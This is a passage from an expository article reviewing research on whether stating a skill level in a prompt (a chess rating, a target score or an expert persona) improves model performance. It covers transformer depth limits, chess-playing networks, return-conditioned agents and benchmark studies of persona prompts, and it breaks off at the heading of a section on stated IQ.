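They first trained small transformers on an abstract version of the problem. Without writing anything down, a two-layer network could keep track of about 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. Networks that learned to write down the running result after every rotation solved lists of 128 rotations every time. When He and colleagues replaced those notes with filler or random symbols, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, no better than guessing.

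Some of the failures must come from training rather than from too few layers. Networks that wrote down the running result only after every second rotation, or less often, did no better than guessing, even though a four-layer network has more than enough layers to combine two rotations.

He and colleagues also prove that no transformer, however it is trained, can beat guessing on a sufficiently long list if it has to answer without first writing out its working. Even the greatest mathematician could only guess at a long enough list if she had to answer at once. The result for transformers still holds if the working is replaced by any text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, a restatement of the question or a fixed line of praise.

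What counts as "sufficiently long" depends on the size of the network, and theorems of this kind can apply only at lengths far beyond those used in practice. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates how long a prompt must be before a different theorem about depth applies to three open models. The shortest such length is a number with more than $10^{34}$ digits. Liu and colleagues add that a problem may need many steps in the worst case but few in most of the cases people care about, and that an approximate answer may need fewer still. They also assume that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time are serial in their sense, which is widely believed but unproven.

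Experiments are therefore a better guide to real models. Kurtulush gave three models the same questions twice, once with answers limited to 32 tokens on most tests and 64 on MATH, and once with room to write out their working. GSM8K contains school math word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions. The scores are percentages.

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, working | MATH, direct | MATH, working | ARC, direct | ARC, working |
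|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 13.8 | 73.6 | 4.7 | 63.3 | 82.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 23.1 | 91.1 | 16.8 | 84.3 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 39.9 | 93.8 | 31.9 | 87.3 | 94.5 | 95.2 |

Writing out the working added at least 53 points on the maths tests and almost nothing on the science questions. On GSM8K, the smaller Qwen model with working scored more than twice as high as the larger one without it. So a model given more room for working can easily seem to surpass a stronger model, or itself with less room.

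The contrast with the science test, ARC, is less reliable because these models may have seen its questions during training. Working also doesn't always help. On the programming test HumanEval, it raised the larger Qwen model's score by 23 points but lowered the smaller one's by 29.

He and colleagues tested newer open models that reason at length before answering. They let each model finish its working, then replaced the working with filler and made the model answer immediately. On a set of 500 problems from MATH, four models' scores fell by between 52 and 60 points. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths competition. These models had learned to answer after real working, so the filler may have confused them as well as removing the steps. The drop may therefore overstate how much the steps contributed.

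In another test, He and colleagues kept only the first part of the working. Qwen3-32B solved 13% of the AIME problems when given the first quarter of the working, 33% when given half, and 60% when given three quarters. These partial workings already stated the right answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases, respectively. On these problems, the model mostly wasn't finding the answer first and then justifying it.

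### More time, search and tools

A novelist can spend a month working out a puzzle that the detective in the story solves in a minute. This is only an apparent exception to Vinge's rule, because the author supplied the extra time. *Vinge's Law* credits the science fiction writer Larry Niven with observing that a character who thinks fast is therefore much easier to write than one who thinks better.

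The article also summarises three tricks from Yudkowsky's advice to writers. An author can plant something useful in an early chapter for the hero to find later, choose only puzzles that the hero can solve, and decide that a clever-sounding plan will work. Yudkowsky says these tricks let an author make a character somewhat more intelligent than the effort would suggest, but that some effort is always necessary.

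None of this helps much when the user brings an integral, because the model can't replace it with an easier one or go back and add a clue to the question. The model can still have the character announce that her answer is correct and that her colleagues are amazed. That would make her answer correct in a novel, but it has no effect on whether she has solved the user's integral correctly.

A model can get more time to compute by writing more tokens, and in theory a transformer can solve more problems when it is allowed more written steps. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that letting the number of steps grow with the logarithm of the input's length helps a little. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can.

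The amount of computation behind a character therefore depends on how much the model writes. A simulated genius who writes out ten times as much working may solve problems she otherwise couldn't, but a plain request that allowed the same amount of working would get the same extra runs of the network.

Extra steps also help a character only if the model has a reliable method for getting them right. When He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the rotation problem in words, it got 62% of lists of four rotations right with its full working, but only 29% of lists of eight. If each rotation carried the same independent risk of error, as in the simple calculation for the chess player, we would expect 38% for lists of eight.

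Search adds computation in another way. A program can have the model propose ten chess moves, explore the likely replies to each and choose the move that leads to the best positions. The combined system may play much better than the model does when it writes a single move. The gain comes from examining more positions and from the method for comparing them, so the prompt doesn't need to name a champion. Deep Blue also got much of its strength from search.

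The difference between describing an ability and supplying it is easiest to see with tools. Suppose two prompts describe a grandmaster with Stockfish running on her laptop, but a developer has connected the model to the real engine in only one case. There, the model can send each position to Stockfish and copy the engine's move, so any character it plays will be superhuman at chess, even one described as a beginner. In the other case, the model has to guess what Stockfish would recommend. Jane's computer of unlimited power, in Nardo's example, also exists only in the story, so it performs no calculations for her.

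## Chess ratings and target scores: tests where the stated skill was measured

Chess ratings are harder to inflate than a stated IQ because they come from game results, so a model trained on games labelled with players' ratings has accurate labels to learn from. An experimenter can then prompt the model with a higher rating than any in its data, have it play, and measure its strength.

The best-known system, Elo, converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated $D$ points above her opponent should score on average

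$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}} .$$

A 100-point rating lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Beginners are rated around 500 and the best professionals around 3000. Only differences between ratings matter, so 2500 on one website may not mean the same as 2500 on another. On Lichess, the free site that supplied most of the games in this research, a 2500 player is rated higher than 99.6% of players, according to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024).

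A high chess rating also doesn't suggest that the text is fiction, so if a model played worse when asked for a rating higher than any in its training data, Nardo's argument wouldn't explain why. More likely, the network would have failed to extend what it learned about ratings to higher ones.

### What a low rating hides

Maia-2 is a transformer trained to predict the moves people play, including their mistakes. It receives the position and both players' ratings, which are sorted into 11 groups from below 1100 to at least 2000. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that this one network predicts human moves better than an earlier set of networks, each trained on players of a particular level.

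A model doesn't always learn to use a label, even when the label is accurate. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a language model trained on chess games and writing about chess. Changing the stated rating barely changed the quality of the model's moves, and the paper suggests the model may have learned one average way of playing for all ratings.

Maia-2 does respond to the rating label. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside the network when it does. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 finds the best move if given a high rating but blunders if given a low one, meaning that its move lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Since the position and the network's weights stay the same, the rating alone causes the change.

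When Maia-2 is given a low rating and leaves its queen to be taken, its internal state usually still contains the information that the queen is in danger. Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 chess concepts. Probes are simple classifiers that try to read a fact about the board from the network's internal state. They were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others.

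Jiao and colleagues then tried to recover the better moves without changing the rating. In one experiment, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move. In another, they left the weights unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. The table shows how often the network chose the best move, in percent.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unaltered | Features amplified | Last layer retrained |
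|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

Scores in the unaltered column rise steeply partly because the table covers only positions where a higher rating fixes the mistake. Over all positions, the rating would matter less. Amplifying relevant features raised the lowest score to 42.7%, while amplifying random ones raised it only to 16.3%, so disturbing the network doesn't fully explain the larger gain.

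The last layer can only recombine what the rest of the network has already worked out, which limits how much it could have learned about playing better when retraining showed it the right moves. When Jiao and colleagues retrained it using only internal states from the highest rating, it still got 80.0% of the positions right at the lowest rating. They trained a separate layer for each concept, and a layer trained on one concept generally did worse than the original on positions involving another. We wouldn't expect that if retraining had made the model a better player overall.

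The concepts all describe the current position, such as which pieces are under attack. Jiao and colleagues didn't test long-term plans, and they don't claim that language models simulate characters of different ability in the same way. In Maia-2, at least, a low rating seems to change how the network uses what it has computed. Raising the rating can therefore recover a lot of skill, but only skill the network already had.

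A model may also estimate a rating that nobody has given it. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studied a model trained only on the moves of games, using a probe trained on the model's internal state to tell players rated below 1550 from players above 2050. Skill was easiest to read in the final layer, so the paper hypothesizes that the model estimates how good the player is and uses the estimate in choosing moves.

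### A rating of 2500 that didn't produce 2500 play

Maia-2 puts all players rated 2000 or above in one group, so a user can't ask it to play specifically like a grandmaster. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues built a model called Allie that accepts any rating. They trained it on 91 million blitz games from Lichess, in which each player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game, and balanced the data so that weak players didn't dominate it.

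It then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table shows how strongly each version played against opponents rated about 1100 and about 2500.

| Version of Allie | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Samples its moves, told to match the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Always plays its most likely move, told to play at 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
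| Matches the opponent, with a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Matches the opponent, with more search at critical moments | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie matched weak players closely. Against the strongest opponents, it played 364 points below the rating it was given, and a player with that deficit would be expected to score about 11%. The rating was truthful and within the range of the training data, but it didn't produce play of that strength.

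Search guided by Allie's own predictions closed the gap. The last version searches longer where Allie predicts a person would think longer. On average it explores about 50 continuations per move, the same as the fixed version. The top and bottom rows used the same network and instruction about ratings, so the difference of almost 400 points came from the extra computation.

This fits the argument about agreeing with a champion on most moves. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues report that their models sometimes gave away pieces in ways that strong players don't when playing without search. One opponent, rated 2038, wrote that a lost piece "seemed to come out of nowhere". A grandmaster has time to check a tempting move for traps even in a fast game, but the network has to choose its move in a single pass.

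A newer network, Maia-3, imitates strong players better. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that it predicts the human move 57.1% of the time, against 55.7% for Allie without search, with gains of up to five percentage points on very strong players. But they didn't measure how well Maia-3 plays when given those players' ratings.

### Asking Maia-3 for a rating no human has

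Maia-3 could answer the question of what happens beyond the data, because its input has room for superhuman ratings. Monroe and colleagues represent a rating as a mixture of two lists of numbers that the network learns in training, a weak vector for a rating of 0 and a strong vector for 5000. For a player rated $k$, the input is

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1 - \gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000 - k}{5000} .$$

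For a rating of 2000, the weak vector gets a weight of 3000/5000, or 0.6, and the strong vector gets 0.4. For a rating of 3500, which is well above any human's, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. A user can therefore request superhuman play in the same way as club-level play.

The network has never seen a game that fits the request, though. Monroe and colleagues trained it on human games from Lichess, drawing equally on 20 rating bands between 600 and 2600, plus one band for everyone below and one for everyone above. At 2600, the strong vector, which represents a rating of 5000, has a weight of 0.52. They call this vector "engine-level", but its values were learned by using mixtures containing it to predict human moves, without any games from chess engines.

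Raising the rating moves the input along a straight line, and a rating of 3500 lies further along it. Play might keep improving there if the network has learned that a larger share of the strong vector means fewer mistakes, or it might level off at the network's best play. It might also get worse, because the rest of the network is nonlinear and training never corrected its moves at 3500.

None of the published studies tested whether Maia-3 plays better, the same or worse when its stated rating goes beyond human levels. Monroe and colleagues compared Maia-3's predictions with human moves at ratings up to about 2950, and there are no human moves at 3500 to compare with. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) varied the rating from 700 to 2500. Jiao and colleagues worked with Maia-2, whose highest rating group is "2000 or more".

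Litman's measurements weakly suggest that little would change. He switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much this affected its score for a particular move. From that he calculated the average depth, in layers, of the computation behind the move. For knight forks, where a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers between ratings of 700 and 2500. Nearly two-thirds of that rise came by 1200, and only about a tenth came after 2000. If playing strength followed the same curve, a rating of 3500 would add very little to it.

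But the depth of the computation is a poor measure of playing strength. When Litman traced blunders in the same way, the computation behind them also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper as the rating rose, even though the network became less likely to play them. To measure strength, someone would have to set Maia-3 to ratings such as 2500, 3000 and 3500 and play it against a fixed opponent. Monroe and colleagues have released their code and data, so the experiment shouldn't be hard.

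They also showed that a very similar network can play much stronger chess if it learns from stronger games. They trained one on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. This network had 191 million parameters, compared with Maia-3's 79 million. Leela played more than 100 Elo points stronger with it than with an older network of about the same size. The skill came from the training games, and the network had no rating input.

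### Outplaying the training data without a label

In the *Transcendence* experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models, some of which outplayed everyone in their training data without being prompted with a rating. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers on Lichess games, excluding players rated above a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The data included moves and results but no ratings, and the models had to infer the board position from the moves alone.

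The explanation is easiest to see with a vote. Suppose three players each choose between two moves, and each picks the right one 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648 .$$

The vote is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single voter. With 101 such players, the vote would be right about 98% of the time.

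Majority voting relies on the players making different mistakes. If they all fall for the same trap, voting won't help. In hard positions it can even lower accuracy. If three players are each independently right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

A model trained on many players' games learns roughly how often they choose each move. When it samples its moves in the ordinary way, it is like picking one of those players at random and playing that player's move. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the players contribute equally in every position, a model sampling this way can't do better than the best player in the data, because its average result is the average of theirs.

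Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model play its most probable move more often. Suppose that with ordinary sampling it plays the best move 30% of the time and each of seven worse moves 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, it plays the best move 56% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it plays the best move almost always, although most of the players it learned from would have played something else.

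Zhang and colleagues measured their models' strength over 300 games each against the engine Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on games by players rated below 1500 did not exceed that rating.

Zhang and colleagues think the data for the 1500 model was too uniform. Weak players make all sorts of mistakes, which cancel out, so a player rated 1000 can be thought of as a noisy version of one rated 1500. Stronger players tend to share the same gaps in their knowledge, so a player rated 1500 may not be a noisy version of one rated 2000. In support of this, the team found that moves in common positions varied less in the 1500 dataset than in the other two. That measurement leaves out most middlegames, because nearly every position in them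 is unique. The models may also have reached their own limit at around 1500, since they were small and had to play without seeing the board.

Most of the benefit of a low temperature came from a few positions. On average, it raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move, but in some positions the gain was more than five. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. These results are what we would expect if averaging mostly removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues stress that they found no sign of the model producing ideas that its players couldn't have had.

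Allie later gave a less favourable result at a higher level of play. Against the strongest opponents, its rating was 124 points higher when it always played its most likely move than when it sampled, but still 240 points below the 2500 it was prompted to play at. Playing the most likely move cancelled some errors, but didn't lift Allie above the players it was imitating. This is consistent with strong players sharing more of their mistakes, which would then cancel less, though Allie's training data also included players of every other level.

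### Requesting a score

Researchers who train agents for video games and simulated robots have tried something close to a prompt for superhuman ability. They label recorded games with the points the player scored, train a network to imitate the recordings, and then ask it for a high score. These labels are also accurate, because the game counts the points.

The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021. In the training data, each step of a recorded game has a label giving the number of points the player scored from that step to the end. The network learns to predict the player's next action from this number and the game so far. To use it, someone sets a target, such as 90 points. If the agent then scores 10, the program lowers the target to 80, and the network chooses its next action as players did when they went on to score 80 more points.

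On several tasks, the agent's score closely followed the target when the target was within the range of the recorded scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues could also set the target above the best recorded score on some games, including the submarine game Seaquest, and they concluded that the method can sometimes extrapolate.

However, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) later found, in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that agents of this kind can perform much worse when the requested score is higher than any in the data. They traced the problem partly to poor training data and partly to the design of the network. Across these tests, requesting a higher score than the data contained sometimes improved performance and sometimes seriously harmed it, even though none of the labels were exaggerated.

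Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning Work for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out when a request is safe. Suppose a game has $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and an action has an unpredictable result with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that players in the data reached the requested score with probability at least $\alpha$ from any starting position. If the target is updated consistently and there is unlimited data, the agent's average score falls short of the request by at most

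$$\varepsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2 .$$

In a game of 10 steps where one action in 10,000 has an unpredictable result, the shortfall is at most 0.12 points if a tenth of the recorded games reached the requested score. If only one game in a thousand reached it, the limit on the shortfall is 10 points. That is the highest possible score in this game, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If no game in the data reached the requested score, $\alpha$ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

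Asking an agent for a rare score is risky because the players who reached it may have been lucky. For example, a game might offer a single choice between a guaranteed 5 points and a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 points. Everyone in the data who scored 10 had gambled, so an agent asked for 10 points will gamble too and average 0.1 points, while an agent asked for 5 will get 5 every time.

A request for a win in chess has the same weakness. The label "White won" applies both to games that White played brilliantly and to games that Black lost through blunders. A model asked to continue a game that White won could satisfy the label by predicting a bad move for Black, which doesn't help against a real opponent. A rating is a better label in this respect because most of the luck cancels out over the many games it reflects.

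### Language models and the written game

In all of these experiments, the researchers built the label into the training. People who played chess with general language models in 2023 and 2024 could only put the label in the prompt. Those models are old now, but these trials are still the most direct tests of whether naming a strong player makes a language model play better chess.

ChatGPT was at first known for making illegal chess moves, but users then found that it could play fairly sensibly if they gave it a particular prompt and sent the full record of the game with every message. In a handful of informal games played this way, ChatGPT-3.5 made legal moves for 20 or 30 moves, and one user estimated its strength at around 1000 Elo. In ordinary chat with the same user, it tried an illegal move by move 8 in one game and by move 14 in another. Because the prompt and the full record were used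 together, we can't tell from these games which of them helped.

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to Lichess and found that it could beat him, a self-described very casual player. It made thousands of moves, all legal, while GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making several illegal moves. Other users estimated the model's rating at about 1800.

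Carlini wrote each game in PGN, the standard notation for chess games, which starts with a header naming the players. His header listed Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, against Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. A model trained on game records would most often have seen players' ability described in this form. Carlini says the high ratings don't matter much, but he didn't run a comparison to test this.

The moves in the record seem to have mattered more. Carlini tried the Bongcloud, a terrible opening played mostly as a joke, in which White moves the king out on the second move. Although the header named famous players, the model answered by moving its own king out, which is one of the worst replies available but one that people playing the joke often choose.

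He also gave the model chess puzzles preceded either by the real game that had led to the position or by a legal but absurd sequence of moves that ended in the same position. The model solved only about half as many puzzles with the absurd sequence.

Carlini offers two explanations. The model may have inferred from the strange moves that the players were weak and played weakly to match, as in the hypothesis that models estimate a player's rating. Or the strange moves may have made it lose track of where the pieces were, in which case it would play badly whoever it was imitating. The results fit both explanations.

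Zhang, Jacob and colleagues used the same header to have GPT-3.5 predict the moves of Lichess players at all levels. The model's first choice matched the human move 53.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the older Maia networks, which were trained on human games to predict human moves. This suggests the header did not make the model play like two world champions, although average and very strong players often choose the same move.

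Another group tested a stated rating more directly in early 2024. They told gpt-3.5-turbo, the conversational version of the model, that it was a chess tutor and should suggest the next move. One version of the prompt added a sentence saying that the move should be at a 2000 Elo level. Removing that sentence barely changed how often the model suggested illegal moves or how good its legal moves were.

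Prompt changes unrelated to skill had large effects. Repeating the task at the end of the user's message made illegal moves much rarer, while adding examples of correctly written moves made illegal moves more common. Among prompts that nearly always produced something resembling a chess move, the share of illegal moves ranged from roughly 5% to just over 25%. The model also did markedly better when continuing games between strong players than games between weak ones, so the quality of the earlier moves may have affected its play more than the sentence about Elo did.

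The same group then trained the model further on good moves, using several ways of writing the game. Some showed the whole game so far as one block of notation, while others showed each move as a separate message, as in a conversation. Both contain the same information, and a person could switch between them with little practice. After the extra training, the models that received one block behaved almost identically regardless of the rest of the prompt, but the models that received separate messages still made more illegal moves than the others.

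Neither kind became as reliable as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which, with no extra training, suggested illegal moves only 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. The two models may have differed in more than format, so this doesn't prove that the conversational one had the same hidden skill. The conversational model came much closer on the quality of its legal moves, where the group couldn't confidently distinguish its best prompts from the other model's. The right notation most clearly affected whether the model could follow the game at all, and telling it to play at 2000 Elo didn't help with that.

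## Tests of expert and genius personas

People use persona prompts such as "You are an expert in law" above a legal question or "You are a senior programmer" above broken code. Since 2023, researchers have compared such prompts on many thousands of questions, and most of the effects on accuracy are small and inconsistent.

### Early experiments

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested expert personas on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The prompts asked, for example, which answer the model would choose if it were a high-school computer science expert. The model did best when the persona's expertise matched the subject, and it did better as an expert in a related subject than in an unrelated one. In high school macroeconomics, it did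 little better than chance even with the matching persona.

This doesn't show that an expert persona beats having no persona, because the experiment didn't test questions without one. Its neutral prompts named a "student", an "average student", a "person" or an "average person". The expert persona could have scored higher because "expert" raised the score or because "average student" lowered it.

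Kong and colleagues (2024) reported that role-play prompts improved reasoning. Some of the roles, such as a coin in a coin-flipping task, had little to do with being clever.

Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) and found no reliable benefit from putting a persona in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's first message. Some roles scored higher than others, but the differences were not consistently explained by how common the role's name was, how closely the prompt resembled the question, or the prompt's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Perplexity should have predicted scores better if an unusual prompt were enough to make a model answer badly.

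Part of the disagreement came from how people ran these experiments. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying the version, and some did not test the models without a persona for comparison.

### What a persona should change, and what it shouldn't

Luz de Araujo and colleagues then ran their own experiment on nine open post-trained models from 2024, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on subjects from law to geometry, all with answers that a program could check. They set the temperature to zero.

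They scored the personas with three measures. Write $M(p, T)$ for the share of questions in task $T$ that a model answers correctly with persona $p$, and $M(\varnothing, T)$ for the share with no persona. The expertise advantage is the difference between an expert and no persona:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T).$$

An expert persona should either improve a model's performance or leave it unchanged. Luz de Araujo and colleagues don't think it has to improve performance, because a good model should already answer well without being told to be an expert.

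Robustness measures the damage from details that have nothing to do with the task. They gave the model one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours, and took the worst result in each group:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(T) = \min_{p \,\in\, \text{irrelevant}} \mathrm{Adv}(p, T).$$

This should be zero, since liking green has no bearing on algebra.

Fidelity measures whether personas' scores rank in the order their descriptions suggest. For example, six education personas ran from "uneducated" through primary, middle and high school to college and graduate level. Fidelity is Kendall's $\tau$, which (if there are no ties) is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, which is 15 for six personas. If the graduate scored lowest and the others were in order, fidelity would be (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. A perfect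 order gives 1 even if only a tenth of a point separates each persona from the next, so high fidelity doesn't mean the description has a large effect.

### What the nine models did

Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. On many of these tasks, they made no significant difference. The best result was from Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37% of the tasks with one kind of expert and got significantly worse on none. With very specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on half as many.

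Depending on the model, the worst irrelevant name or colour significantly changed the score on 14% to 59% of the tasks. Most of these changes were drops, the largest of almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust to these details.

These figures call for some caution because they come from the worst persona in each group. If no name had any real effect, and each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful by luck, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of twelve independent results looked harmful. The actual results share a baseline, so they aren't independent, but picking the worst of twelve still exaggerates the damage from a typical name. Luck is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 points, though, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues still found a significant loss when they averaged over the irrelevant personas.

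Education, subject and specialisation had small effects on average. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose with each step up, and the last column multiplies that rise by the number of steps.

| What the description varied | Levels | Gain per step | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Uneducated to graduate (six) | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Match with the task | Unrelated, related or exact field | 0.2 | 0.4 |
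| Specialisation | Broad, focused or niche | 0.8 | 1.6 |

All three trends were statistically significant, but on most individual tasks the specialisation levels showed no reliable order. The graduate persona also broke the pattern for education. Surprisingly, experts in the right field scored only 0.4 points higher than experts in an unrelated field, so matching the expert to the task apparently helps very little. On the maths tasks, for example, the unrelated experts specialised in health, history, law, philosophy and psychology.

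The gain from specialisation is also hard to interpret. Luz de Araujo and colleagues wrote one set of experts by hand, with a fixed persona for each task, such as "an expert in biology". Gemma-2-27B wrote the other set, which had a broad, a focused and a niche expert for each question, for example experts in history, ancient history and Minoan civilization. Only the focused and niche personas produced significant gains over no persona. The handwritten and broad personas had small positive effects that could have been due to chance.

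A persona written for one question can contain a hint about it. The examples given to Gemma included a word problem about the price of a house and its lot, with the persona "an expert in linear systems", which suggests setting up equations. Another task tested whether a model would follow a passage that contradicts what it has learned. One example persona for that task was an expert in applying information from such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which includes an instruction for the task. The most successful personas in this experiment may therefore have worked partly because they contained hints or instructions. Those closest to a pure description of ability had no clear effect.

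Results also varied by subject in a similar way across models. A persona's expertise helped or did no harm in history, but it hurt or failed to help in physics and engineering.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to improve the personas with extra instructions. In one version, they told the model not to let irrelevant attributes affect its answer. In another, they had the model answer without a persona first, then revise that answer in character. The instructions made small models perform worse overall. In the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, the instructions reduced the harm from names and colours while preserving the occasional benefit of expert personas.

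### Better-looking answers

Those 27 tasks all had an answer key. Persona prompts do better in tests where a judge scores the writing.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) used both kinds of test on six models. Their personas covered eight fields, such as maths and writing, and four behaviours, such as being a critic, each in a long, a short and a minimal version. They measured judged quality with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests to which another language model scores the answers out of 10. The long expert personas raised scores in five of its eight categories, including by 0.65 points for extracting information from text and 0.60 for science and engineering. They lowered scores by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for maths.

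On MMLU, where the model only has to choose the right option, every version of the persona lowered accuracy. The model scored 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the minimal one and 66.3% with the long one.

Hu and colleagues asked a model to write an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, the model wrote a short request that scored 7 out of 10. With a writing persona, it added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list of points to comment on, and the email scored 9. Most people would probably prefer the longer email, but writing it doesn't require any skill that the model lacked without the persona.

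In one maths example, a persona led Mistral-7B to a wrong answer. The question was how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Without a persona, the model counted one outcome out of 36 that totals less than 3 and correctly answered 35/36. When prompted as a maths expert, it counted nine such outcomes, and its score fell from 9 to 1.5. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so a few answers like this can account for a model's average change in a category.

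In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each one with no role, with a general expert role, and with a role chosen by each of two methods from a library of 38 detailed prompts. One method picked the role whose text was most similar to the question. The other, called hybrid, had a second model choose from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then gave each answer separate scores from 1 to 5 for different qualities, without knowing which prompt had produced it.

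| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Safety | Clarity | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.69 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.63 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Role chosen by similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Role chosen by the hybrid method | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.81 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The roles made the answers seem more expert but less clear, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. The accuracy scores are also the judge's opinion, because the questions had no answer key.

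The detailed prompts asked for specialist framing and professional terminology, so the increase in depth is unsurprising. Answers written in the chosen roles were also substantially longer, and Xiao and colleagues point out that automated judges tend to favour length. The role helped slightly on 850 questions asking for advice, where the hybrid method averaged 4.40 against 4.38 for no role. On 284 questions asking for a concept to be explained, no role did better, by 4.44 to 4.32. A person with chest pain may well prefer a cautious answer in a doctor's manner, but that preference is about the answer's form.

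### A competition instead of an expert

There are fewer tests of newer models. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, compared nine ways of writing a programming task for GPT-5.5. They ran each style nine times on each of five tasks, for 405 runs in all.

None of the nine styles is an expert persona. They include a minimal version, a formal specification, a checklist, an explanation for a student and a request to plan first. The closest one tells the model that it is competing against other solvers and should write the strongest program it can. This describes a situation and asks for effort without describing the model's ability.

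The competition style did well on two of the three tasks that measured accuracy, all taken from the International Olympiad in Informatics. On Prisoner Challenge, it averaged 79 out of 100, while the other styles averaged between 58 and 75. Its median was 80, and every other style had a median of 65. On Message, it averaged 36, while the others averaged between 29 and 32, but the differences between styles were no longer significant after a correction for testing five tasks. The style made no detectable difference on the remaining Olympiad task or on one of the two tasks that measured program speed.

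GPT-5.5 wrote only one prompt in each style for each task, so the result on Prisoner Challenge may be due to that particular prompt rather than its style. The prompts also differed in content. On one speed task, the competition prompt was one of two that mentioned the random structure of the input. Competitive wording may also have led the model to reason for longer. The experiment is a reason to try such wording on more problems, but it can't show whether calling GPT-5.5 a champion programmer would help.

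### Has anyone tested a stated IQ?

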